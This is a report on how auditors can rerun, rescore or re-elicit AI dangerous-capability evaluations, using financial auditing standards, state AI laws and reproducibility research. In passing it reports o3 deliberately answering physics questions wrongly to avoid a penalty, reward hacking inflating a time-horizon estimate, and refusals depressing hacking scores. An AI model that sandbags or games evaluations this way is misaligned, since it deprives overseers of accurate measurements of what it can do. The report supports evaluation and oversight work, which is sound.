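# Reperformance of AI capability evaluations as audit evidence

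## Capability evaluations, audit evidence and what a rerun is

AI developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone design a biological weapon. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do on a stated set of tasks, scored by a stated rule. Several companies have safety policies that require them to add safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability, called the threshold. Because the company that wants to release the model also runs the test and keeps the record, other people have reason to check that record. They can run the evaluation again or examine how the company ran it.

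Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 exercises in breaking into computer systems. The model attempts each exercise once and solves 34. The developer's policy sets the threshold for extra safeguards against hacking at 50%, so its safety team records "34%, below threshold" and the developer releases the model without them. Weeks later, an auditor receives the file and has to say whether anyone can rely on the result.

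Real determinations are more complicated. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places three models below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 does not cross its threshold for automated AI research, partly on the ground that the model is not close to substituting for the company's own scientists and engineers. Such a judgement can't be reduced to one percentage, but it still draws on scores, and every score is produced by a similar chain of steps.

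### One evaluation, taken apart

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a real evaluation of this kind. It used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking exercises in which the model must find a hidden string of text, the flag. The model attempted each exercise ten times, for 400 attempts in total, and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. It worked inside an isolated virtual computer where it could run commands and Python code. An attempt passed if the model submitted the right flag, with no limit on the number of guesses.

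They ran the test in Inspect, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Inspect writes a log file for every run, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields of that file one by one. Developers often have tools of their own, but the list gives a fair idea of what an auditor can hope to find. Applied to the 34% case, it looks roughly like this:

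| Step | In the 34% case | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | One saved version of the model's weights, from shortly before release | The model's name in the log; a fingerprint of the weights file, if the developer keeps one |
| Harness | Software that lets the model run commands, see the output and try again | Code version, package versions, prompts, tool settings |
| Tasks | 100 exercises | Name of the task set, ID of each task, configuration of the virtual computers |
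| Token budget | 2 million tokens per attempt | The limit, and the tokens each attempt used |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words) and reasoning effort | Generation settings |
| The attempts | One per task | 100 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did |
| Scorer | Does the submitted flag match? | Scorer's name and settings, a score for each attempt |
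| Exclusion rule | Refusals count as failures; crashed attempts run again | Error messages, retries, attempts that someone struck out, with author and reason |
| Aggregate score | 34 out of 100 | The score, with the number of attempts planned and the number completed |
| Comparison with threshold | 34% against 50% | A memo or meeting minutes, outside the log |

Some of these records are weaker evidence than they appear, because the log identifies the model only by name, and a name does not specify a set of weights. A developer may save many checkpoints in the weeks before a release and test an early one. The named model may not even be the one that answered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of Claude Fable 5 in the coding tool Claude Code. When Anthropic's protections flagged a prompt, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The tool recorded the switch in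 a separate log event but not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured.

Inspect records the identifier of the last saved version of the code, and a "dirty" flag that shows whether the folder also held changes not yet saved as a version. If the flag is on, the auditor cannot recover the exact code from the identifier alone. Operators can also change some limits during a run. Inspect lists those changes separately from the launch settings, so an auditor who reads only the launch settings may have the wrong limits for most of the attempts.

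The log of the final run does not cover the work that came before it. Getting a model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation, takes trial and error with prompts, tools and settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to do this tuning on one part of the tasks and to report results on another part that they have not looked at. It also tells them to record the settings they tried and discarded, and the reasons for their final choice. An auditor of a below-threshold result should ask for that record early. If the engineers found a harness that solved 55% of the practice tasks and the company then reported a score from a plainer one, the final log would not show that the better harness existed.

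The rule for leaving attempts out changes the denominator. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four attempts: one right answer, one wrong answer, one attempt on which the scoring code crashed, and one for which the grader gave no readable verdict. Inspect reports 1/2 because it counts only the first two. If the third attempt had crashed while the model was still working, and the operator had told Inspect to score unfinished work, the result could have been 1/3.

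In the 34% case, the same choice could decide the outcome. Suppose 32 of the 66 failures were refusals. The score is 34/100 if refusals count as failures, but if the developer drops them it is 34/68, or exactly 50%, which puts the model on the threshold. By default, Inspect scores a detected refusal as zero and keeps it in the denominator. When it averages repeated attempts at a task, it also removes the label that separates refusals from wrong answers, so the auditor has to count refusals from the individual attempts.

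Reviewers can also exclude successes, and their judgement about which to accept can change the result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated reliability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, first estimated about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

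People also correct scores after a run. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes an editing function that keeps the old value beside the new one and records who made the change and why. It also warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it. An edit history therefore helps an auditor follow honest corrections but gives little protection against someone who rewrites the file. For several model providers, Inspect also stores an identifier for each request, which an auditor could match against the records of the system that served the model.

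### How auditors gather evidence

Financial auditors have standard names for the ways they check a company's work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of companies listed in the United States, defines them in *AS 1105*. Inquiry means asking knowledgeable people, here the engineers who ran the test. Observation means watching others carry out a procedure, such as the team running its next evaluation. Inspection means examining records, which here include code, settings and transcripts. Recalculation means checking the arithmetic. Reperformance means independently carrying out a procedure that company staff originally performed.

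Reperforming an AI model's evaluation to check its score can mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "rerunning"

Rescoring applies the scoring rule again to the saved outputs, without running the tested model. It checks whether the grading and the arithmetic were right. Inspect has a command for it, and UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* notes that a separate scoring step saves the time and cost of generating new answers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a scoring bug in METR's task suite HCAST that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor who reuses the developer's scorer will reproduce its bugs, so somebody has to read the scoring code or write a second version. If another AI model does the grading, rescoring runs that grader again, and its verdicts may change.

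Rescoring assumes the saved outputs are genuine, while replay tests whether this model produced them. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The auditor feeds the saved text back through the checkpoint and checks whether this model would plausibly have chosen those tokens. Text from a different model should fit badly. A good fit shows only that the model could have produced these outputs, and the developer might still have made 300 attempts and kept the worst 100.

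In a rerun, the auditor uses the same tasks, model, harness, budget and scoring to generate new outputs and check whether the procedure reproduces the score. Inspect can export the settings of an old run into a file that starts a new one, but the auditor still needs the checkpoint itself, the original code and working copies of the task environments. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a second score of 31% or 37% would not by itself contradict the first. The auditor therefore needs to decide in advance how far apart the two scores may be.

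In re-elicitation, the auditor uses a different or stronger setup, perhaps a better harness or ten times the budget, to test whether the capability is really as low as the developer reported. If the model now solves 60 of the 100 exercises, the developer's 34% may still be an accurate record of the original run. Re-elicitation is a new test of the same capability. It is not reperformance under the PCAOB definition, because company staff never carried out the auditor's procedure.

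### An accurate number and a sound conclusion

So the auditor may be checking either that the model scored 34% under the recorded conditions or that it lacks the dangerous capability. The company relied on the second claim when it released the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation. An audit, as the paper uses the term, includes both.

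Kirgis and colleagues describe a chain of inferences from the score to the capability, and from the capability to useful and safe deployment. Any of these inferences can be wrong even when the score is correct. Dubois and colleagues found an example in their hacking test. The scores were unexpectedly low, and when the researchers read transcripts they saw the model declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" caught a few of these cases and missed others, because models phrase refusals in many different ways. The scorer had counted the flags correctly. In a rerun, the model would have refused in the same way and the score would probably have been similar. But a hacker who found a way around the refusals would have had a more capable tool than the score suggested.

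Tool errors and deliberate wrong answers can lower a score, as refusals do. In the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks in some cases, and adding missing tools often raised performance by more than 10%. In one test, OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. A rerun with the same setup is likely to repeat these problems, which matter most when a record puts a model below a threshold. Leaked answers and shortcuts raise a score, so a developer who misses them will usually be more cautious than necessary.

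OpenAI says evaluators should report a result as a lower-bound estimate when performance is still improving at the largest budget they could manage. This is a problem for the auditor, because if 34% is a lower bound, reproducing it exactly does not establish that the model is below 50%.

Outsiders have started to ask this second question about published determinations. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR, in an independent review of the public evidence, pointed out how much that conclusion depends on human-intensive evaluations, which nobody can repeat by simply rerunning a script.

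### Who does the checking

Internal auditors have the closest access to the evidence. They work for the developer but outside the team that ran the test, so they can in principle get the checkpoint, the code and the computing power. But they work for the same company as the people who want the model released.

Outside assessors such as METR work by agreement with the company. In its account of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. Brundage and colleagues note that such work is usually done under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication. Government institutes such as UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test some models before release and have found safety issues that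 developers then fixed.

None of these groups has an agreed rulebook. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they would have the right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports objections to the proposal, including those of Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argued that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

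Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-level scale by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lower levels the auditor relies on information from the company, while at the highest the auditor can rule out material deception. They place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. An outside auditor with the 34% file would therefore probably have to accept some of it on the developer's word, perhaps including which checkpoint the model's name referred to.

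## What auditing standards, laws and company frameworks ask for

Financial auditors work under rules about how far they may rely on what a company tells them. The PCAOB wrote AS 1105 for audits of company accounts, but the standard's general comparison of different kinds of evidence applies fairly well to AI evaluations.

Under AS 1105, asking company staff is never enough evidence by itself. If the engineers tell the auditor that they tested the checkpoint the company later released, the auditor still needs something that doesn't depend on their memory or honesty, such as a fingerprint of the weights file that matches the released model. Watching the engineers work provides evidence only about the period in which the auditor watches, and people may do the job differently when watched. A team that repeats its evaluation in front of an auditor will probably be more careful about the token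 limit than it was the first time.

The PCAOB's AS 1105 also ranks evidence by its source. In general, evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is more reliable than evidence from the company, original documents are more reliable than copies, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain through someone else. AS 1105 gives no reason for preferring direct evidence, but one reason is that company staff can select, tidy or alter evidence they handle. They have less opportunity to do so when the auditor launches a rerun than when the company exports a log. But the rerun is still only partly direct evidence if the company installed the harness and runs the server that responds under the model's name.

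Evidence must also be relevant, which the PCAOB says depends partly on whether a procedure tests for overstatement or understatement. An auditor checking a company's profits usually worries that they are too high. With a below-threshold score, the concern is that the score is too low, since that would benefit the company. A rerun with the company's own harness is a weak test for understatement because it repeats whatever held the score down. Repeating the rerun ten times doesn't help much. AS 1105 states the general principle that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

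An auditor who can't check all 100 exercises has to choose some, and the method of choosing limits what the auditor can conclude. Suppose the auditor picks the 12 failures that look most suspicious and finds that tool errors caused five of them. The auditor can't project that rate to the other 54 failures, because the 12 were not a representative sample. To draw a conclusion about all 66 failures, the auditor would need a sample meant to represent them. If a rerun gives a success rate of 52% where the record has 34%, the auditor can't average the two figures, because AS 1105 requires further work to resolve the inconsistency.

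### Why reperformance ranks highest, and for what

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard on auditing a company's internal controls, lists four procedures in order of how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and reperformance. The auditor should also obtain more evidence as the risk rises. Together these points seem to favour rerunning AI capability evaluations, since a wrong answer about weapons or hacking could do serious harm, but they may not settle the question.

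But the ranking is about controls, which are checks that a company builds into its own process to prevent or catch mistakes. In the 34% case, one control might be a rule that a second engineer must approve every attempt removed from the record. To reperform it, the auditor applies the exclusion rule to the full list of attempts and sees whether the same ones drop out. This requires the logs but no access to the model. Much of the reperformance that AS 2201 describes would be like this, and it would cost far less than rerunning the evaluation.

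The PCAOB also separates the design of a control from its operation. Auditors test the design through inquiry, observation and inspection, and add reperformance when they test whether staff operated the control as designed. The same distinction is useful for evaluations. A rerun will repeat a design flaw, such as a harness that lacks a tool any real hacker would have. But if someone entered a budget of 200,000 tokens per attempt when the documented budget was 2 million, a rerun from the documented procedure has a good chance of exposing that operating error.

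The walkthrough may be the most useful procedure in AS 2201 for an auditor with little time. The auditor follows a single transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning the staff at the important steps. With the 34% file, the auditor could follow one hacking exercise: open the task files, start the virtual computer, read the transcript, apply the scorer, find the resulting 0 or 1 in the total, and then find the total in the memo that approved the release. A walkthrough of one exercise provides little evidence about the other 99 scores. But it can reveal that the score in the memo came from a different run than the one in the log, which an auditor doing a full rerun might miss if the two scores were close.

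Auditors often test a control months before the year-end date their report covers. AS 2201 then requires them to decide what extra evidence they need for the remaining period, considering how long it is and whether anything significant has changed. A developer that tests a checkpoint three weeks before release has a similar gap to cover. If it trained the model further in those weeks, a perfect rerun of the evaluation on that checkpoint would confirm the recorded result without testing the released model.

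The standard also sensibly reflects that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. A few transcripts in which the virtual computer never started, but which the scorer still counted as failures by the model, could be enough to stop anyone relying on the 34%, whereas a few clean transcripts would not be enough to accept it.

Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, information is sufficient if another informed and competent person could use it to repeat the audit work and reach the same conclusions. This applies to the auditor's records as well as the developer's, so an internal auditor who reruns the hacking test has to keep the same settings, code versions and transcripts that the auditor expects from the engineers.

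### A score is partly a count and partly an estimate

Reperforming a bank reconciliation should give one answer. The auditor matches the bank's statement against the company's ledger and checks whether the entries account for the difference. Parts of the 34% file also have one right answer. The auditor can count the attempts in the log to check that there are 100. If the scorer only compares strings of text, rescoring the saved outputs should give 34 every time, and any other number means that somebody made a mistake.

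The statement that the model is below the 50% threshold is closer to an accounting estimate, such as the amount a bank expects to lose on its loans. The PCAOB's *AS 2501* describes an estimate as a measurement that generally involves subjective assumptions and measurement uncertainty. The threshold statement involves both, because someone chose the token budget, the harness and how to treat refusals, and the model's answers vary from run to run.

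AS 2501 allows auditors to test an estimate in one or more of three ways. They can test the process that produced it, compare it with an expectation they develop themselves, or check it against later events.

Testing the process means examining the company's methods, data and significant assumptions, which for an evaluation is mostly inspection. Under the standard, if the company has changed its method, the auditor should find out why, and if different methods give significantly different estimates, the auditor should understand why the company chose the one it used. The auditor would need that explanation if the score came from a simpler harness than the best one the engineers tried. The assumptions that deserve most attention include those where a small change moves the result a lot and those that are open to manipulation or bias, and the treatment of refusals in the 34% case is both.

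The PCAOB also asks auditors to look for bias in the estimates in a set of accounts, both individually and together. The same idea applies to the choices made within one AI evaluation. A modest token budget, a simple harness and counting refusals as failures are each defensible, but if every such choice lowers the score, the auditor has a reason to doubt the result.

An independent expectation is the closest match to rerunning the evaluation. Auditors may use some or all of their own methods, data and assumptions, but they must test any they take from the company as they would if they were testing the company's process. A plain rerun takes nearly everything from the company, including the tasks, harness, budget and scorer. On this analogy, an auditor whose rerun gives 35% still has to inspect the procedure before saying anything about the capability.

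Re-elicitation relies much less on the company's own evaluation. If the auditor uses a different harness or a larger budget, AS 2501 requires a reasonable basis for those choices, as it does whenever auditors use their own methods. Wanting to use more tokens is not a sufficient reason if no plausible attacker would spend the money. The auditor can also express the expectation as a range, if the range includes only reasonable outcomes and is supported by adequate evidence. Ranges suit capability scores well. A range of 30% to 60% would often reflect the uncertainty accurately, but it includes the 50% threshold, so the auditor couldn't use it to support the company's decision.

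Using evidence from later events is the least familiar approach for AI, and it can be inexpensive for a released model. Suppose an outside researcher gets the same model to solve 60 of the exercises two months after release. Under AS 2501, later events can be relevant to the extent that they reflect conditions at the measurement date, and the auditor must consider what has changed since. If the weights are the same and the researcher used tools that were already available at that date, the new result is strong evidence that the original determination was too low. If the developer has updated the model, or the researcher relied on much better software released since, the result is weaker evidence about the original date. It may still matter for safety, because the threshold is meant to protect people from what attackers can do with the model while it is in use.

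The analogy is limited because borrowers eventually repay their loans or default, so the bank learns roughly how good its estimate was. A capability determination may never be tested this way. It is shown to be wrong if someone extracts the dangerous capability, but it could still be wrong if two months pass without a report of anyone doing so. Financial estimates also have to follow outside accounting rules, whereas an AI developer usually sets the threshold in its own safety framework, chooses the test and interprets the score.

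### What the developers' own forum recommends

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, describes the options in similar terms. Its August 2025 report, *Third-Party Assessments*, separates "confirmation", in which outsiders check the developer's own work, from "robustness" assessments, in which they apply their own methods, including re-elicitation. Confirmation takes three forms with different limits.

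| Form of confirmation | What the assessor does | Limits the forum gives |
|---|---|---|
| Replication testing | Runs key evaluations again, ideally with the same prompts and scoring | Time and computing cost; secret techniques or infrastructure that the company cannot safely share; answers that vary from run to run |
| Methodology review | Examines whether the tests measure the right thing, cover enough and use sound scoring and statistics | Misses coding errors and faults that appear only when someone runs the test |
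| Holistic review | Follows the argument from the results to the safety conclusion | Depends on the reviewer; documents show the intended design, which may differ from what staff did; covers one point in time |

Assessors rarely repeat everything. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they more commonly pick results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold, such as a finding that a model falls narrowly below a dangerous level of autonomous AI research. They may need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. The forum acknowledges that this is often difficult. Successful replication can reveal mistakes in the original test, unexpected sensitivity to small changes in a prompt, or settings such as temperature that affected the result.

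Methodology review covers questions that can't be settled by rerunning a test. If a model scores high on a test about dangerous pathogens, a reviewer with the right training can judge whether the score shows an ability to make a weapon or only a good knowledge of microbiology. The forum also says that capture-the-flag exercises may measure puzzle-solving more than the ability to carry out real cyberattacks. It recommends doing these reviews early, while the developer can still change the test.

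The limit it states for this kind of review is a little too strict when applied to inspection in general. A reviewer who sees only the design documents will miss a crashed tool, but one who also reads the transcripts can see the crash, just as Dubois and colleagues found refusals in theirs. The forum's list of documents for methodology review includes test specifications, scoring rubrics and statistical methods but doesn't mention transcripts, which an auditor working from that list should add.

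Holistic review comes closest to the decision the company made. The reviewer looks for unstated assumptions, selective use of favourable results, and treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that the danger is absent. This last mistake is an obvious risk with the 34% result.

The forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a critical threshold, and that models near or above one might also benefit from robustness assessment. That fits the PCAOB's principle that higher risk calls for more evidence. But the approach is somewhat circular, because a model's distance from the threshold is judged by the developer's own score. A model whose capabilities were badly underestimated would appear to need only the lighter check. The document also describes practices that member companies use or have considered, rather than commitments or a binding standard, and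 it recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary.

### What the law requires

New York came close to turning such suggestions into legal duties for the records that a rerun needs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025. As passed, it would have required large developers to record their specific tests and results, where reasonably possible, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years.

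The clause was about repeating the procedure and did not guarantee the same result. It gave third parties no right to see the records or use the model, and the state attorney general's express right of access covered the company's safety protocol. Still, the clause would have preserved the prompts, settings and task versions that an auditor needs. The same bill required developers to describe how they test whether someone could make a model more dangerous by running it with more computing power or combining it with other software, which comes close to requiring a plan for re-elicitation.

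The final version of New York's RAISE Act omits the replication clause. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment, printed as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the earlier article. Large developers must now publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds and how they use third parties. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers must still keep any information they redact from published documents for five years, but this rule does not require them to keep the log of every test.

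California's law is much the same on this point. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* finds that neither law explicitly requires developers to perform specific tests, which leaves open how much testing is enough to comply. A developer could therefore publish an accurate summary of an evaluation that no outsider can repeat. New York's law, and apparently California's, prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The New York text makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

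Illinois went further by requiring an audit in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the company has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must explain each deviation in a report, which the company publishes with redactions. A company that fails to get the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

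Auditors should get better access than under the other state laws. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. An auditor could argue that this covers transcripts and evaluation code. It is much less clear whether "materials" includes a working copy of the model and enough computing power to run it.

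The act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. That phrase comes from financial auditing, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that capability evaluations lack technical standards. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports a related objection from the trade group TechNet, whose representative said the state would be requiring private actors to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection has some merit, but financial auditors routinely make subjective determinations about estimates, and AS 2501 sets requirements for how they do so. Illinois requires audits without an equivalent standard for capability scores.

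What an auditor can check therefore depends largely on what each company writes in its own framework. An Illinois auditor can check whether a developer kept a promise to let outsiders replicate any result near a threshold, but a developer that promises only to "consider" outside testing could comply without ever allowing a rerun. The AI Assurance Levels, a four-level scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, would make this difference visible, but an auditor would still have to decide which evaluations to rerun.

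The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls in its Appendix 3 for rigorous evaluations that are valid and reproducible. Reproducible means, roughly, that others could get consistent results with the same inputs, code and conditions. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate a model itself when the company's information is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including through its source code. The Commission could use that access to repeat the company's test or to run a stronger one. A stronger test would give it better evidence about whether it was safe to rely on a determination that the model was below a threshold.

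## Experiments that repeat the same evaluation

An auditor who reruns the 34% hacking test with the same model, harness, tasks and budget will get different transcripts and quite possibly a different score. This can happen even if neither the developer nor the auditor made a mistake. Several research groups have repeated identical evaluations, in some cases dozens of times, to find out how much the results vary and why.

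### Why an unchanged evaluation gives different outputs

Some of the variation is deliberate. The software around a language model usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. If the temperature is set to zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same text.

In practice it often doesn't, because computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1230 and 4 first, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Real chips keep more digits, but a large model does billions of such operations for each token. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can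 change which one the model picks.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that the answer to one request can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, split up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. Engineers often blamed differences in output on the many parallel parts of a graphics chip, which can finish at unpredictable times and change the order of addition. The article shows that this explanation is mostly wrong, since the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on such a chip, gives exactly the same result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports He's account. It found that on Nvidia chips,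 with the batch held fixed, outputs repeated exactly except where the software used a type of operation that has become rare.

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the next, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

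A model's text can change between runs without changing its score. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller Qwen model 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. Load alone changed the text on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A small difference has much more room to grow when an agent, a model that uses tools, works through a task over many steps than when a model solves a short maths problem.

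An agent's tools and surroundings can also change between runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow services, rate limits and retries among the causes. In that paper's tests, a question that took longer than 120 seconds was marked wrong, so a slow search service could lower the model's score. The makers of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line, reset the time, processor and memory allowances in version 4.0 and got fewer timeouts and errors. They followed a method from *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, which reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the machines with the most and least resources on an earlier version. An auditor whose virtual machines have less memory than the developer's could therefore get a lower score while following the written procedure exactly.

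Sometimes the environment fails altogether. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, because of infrastructure trouble. An auditor who gets all 500 working would calculate the score over a different number of problems.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software and resets that software to an identical starting state before every run. Even so, one model's score on one task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 across runs.

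AI graders add some variation of their own. Mustahsan and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to mark answers and did not check whether it would give the same answer the same verdict twice, though they expected the effect to be small. *AgentLens* (2026) offers some support for that expectation. Its evaluators ran one coding agent five times in the same configuration and found that 60.5% of the variance came from whether the agent reached a verified final state, rather than from the AI judge's scores. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, presumably because gains on some cases offset losses on others.

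### Serving a model so that its answers repeat

Batch-invariant kernels are slower than ordinary ones. In a separate speed test by Thinking Machines Lab with a small model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 with the lab's first batch-invariant version and 42 after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that required a repeatable answer forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut output by 56%.

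Newer methods make runs repeatable with less loss of speed. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues measured a delay per token of 1.67 to 10.3 times normal in the built-in repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, and 1.04 to 1.17 times normal in their own system, Detent. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed size instead of replacing the kernels, and produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant serving. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese developer's report on its own model, describes repeatable kernels throughout training and use, with little loss of speed.

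*Vosti* (2026) notes that vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek have all brought versions of the technique into production software, but there is little public sign that developers use it for dangerous-capability evaluations. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation describes a mode, still in beta, for debugging, reinforcement learning and testing larger systems. DeepSeek cites debugging and consistent training, and LMSYS recommended its mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

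For 100 hacking exercises, a slowdown of a third or even a half seems acceptable. The conditions for matching outputs may be harder to meet, because the auditor needs the same model, software build, type of chip and division of work between chips. If a tool returns something different halfway through an attempt, the model also receives different text and can take different steps, even if its arithmetic is fully repeatable.

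Repeatable serving doesn't require temperature zero. The software can take a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, and Xin and colleagues used seeds to repeat all 512 sampled answers from each of three models bit for bit. Replay also keeps the texts from diverging, since the saved tokens fix the path. An auditor who gets 34 again with the developer's seeds has thoroughly checked the record, but still doesn't know how lucky the original run was. Other seeds might have given 29 or 39, so the auditor also needs runs whose random draws can differ.

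### How far scores move

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two temperatures for each model, its usual one and zero. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten runs.

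| Model | Harness | Usual temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

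The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The spread was no smaller at temperature zero in any of the six pairs, and was larger in four. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increase may be due to chance. The team ran two of the models on its own machines and reached Devstral-2 through its developer's hosted service, so the variation was not specific to one server.

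One model, DeepSWE-preview, scored 11 points lower at temperature zero in one harness and 15 points lower in the other. An auditor who chose temperature zero to get a steadier result would have tested a weaker agent. If the recorded result was below the threshold, that error would favour the developer.

These figures come from 500 coding tasks, and a smaller test is noisier because its score averages over fewer tasks. If each of 100 hacking exercises varied as much from run to run as each of these coding tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would become about 3.4. A tolerance that suits one test therefore can't be assumed to suit another.

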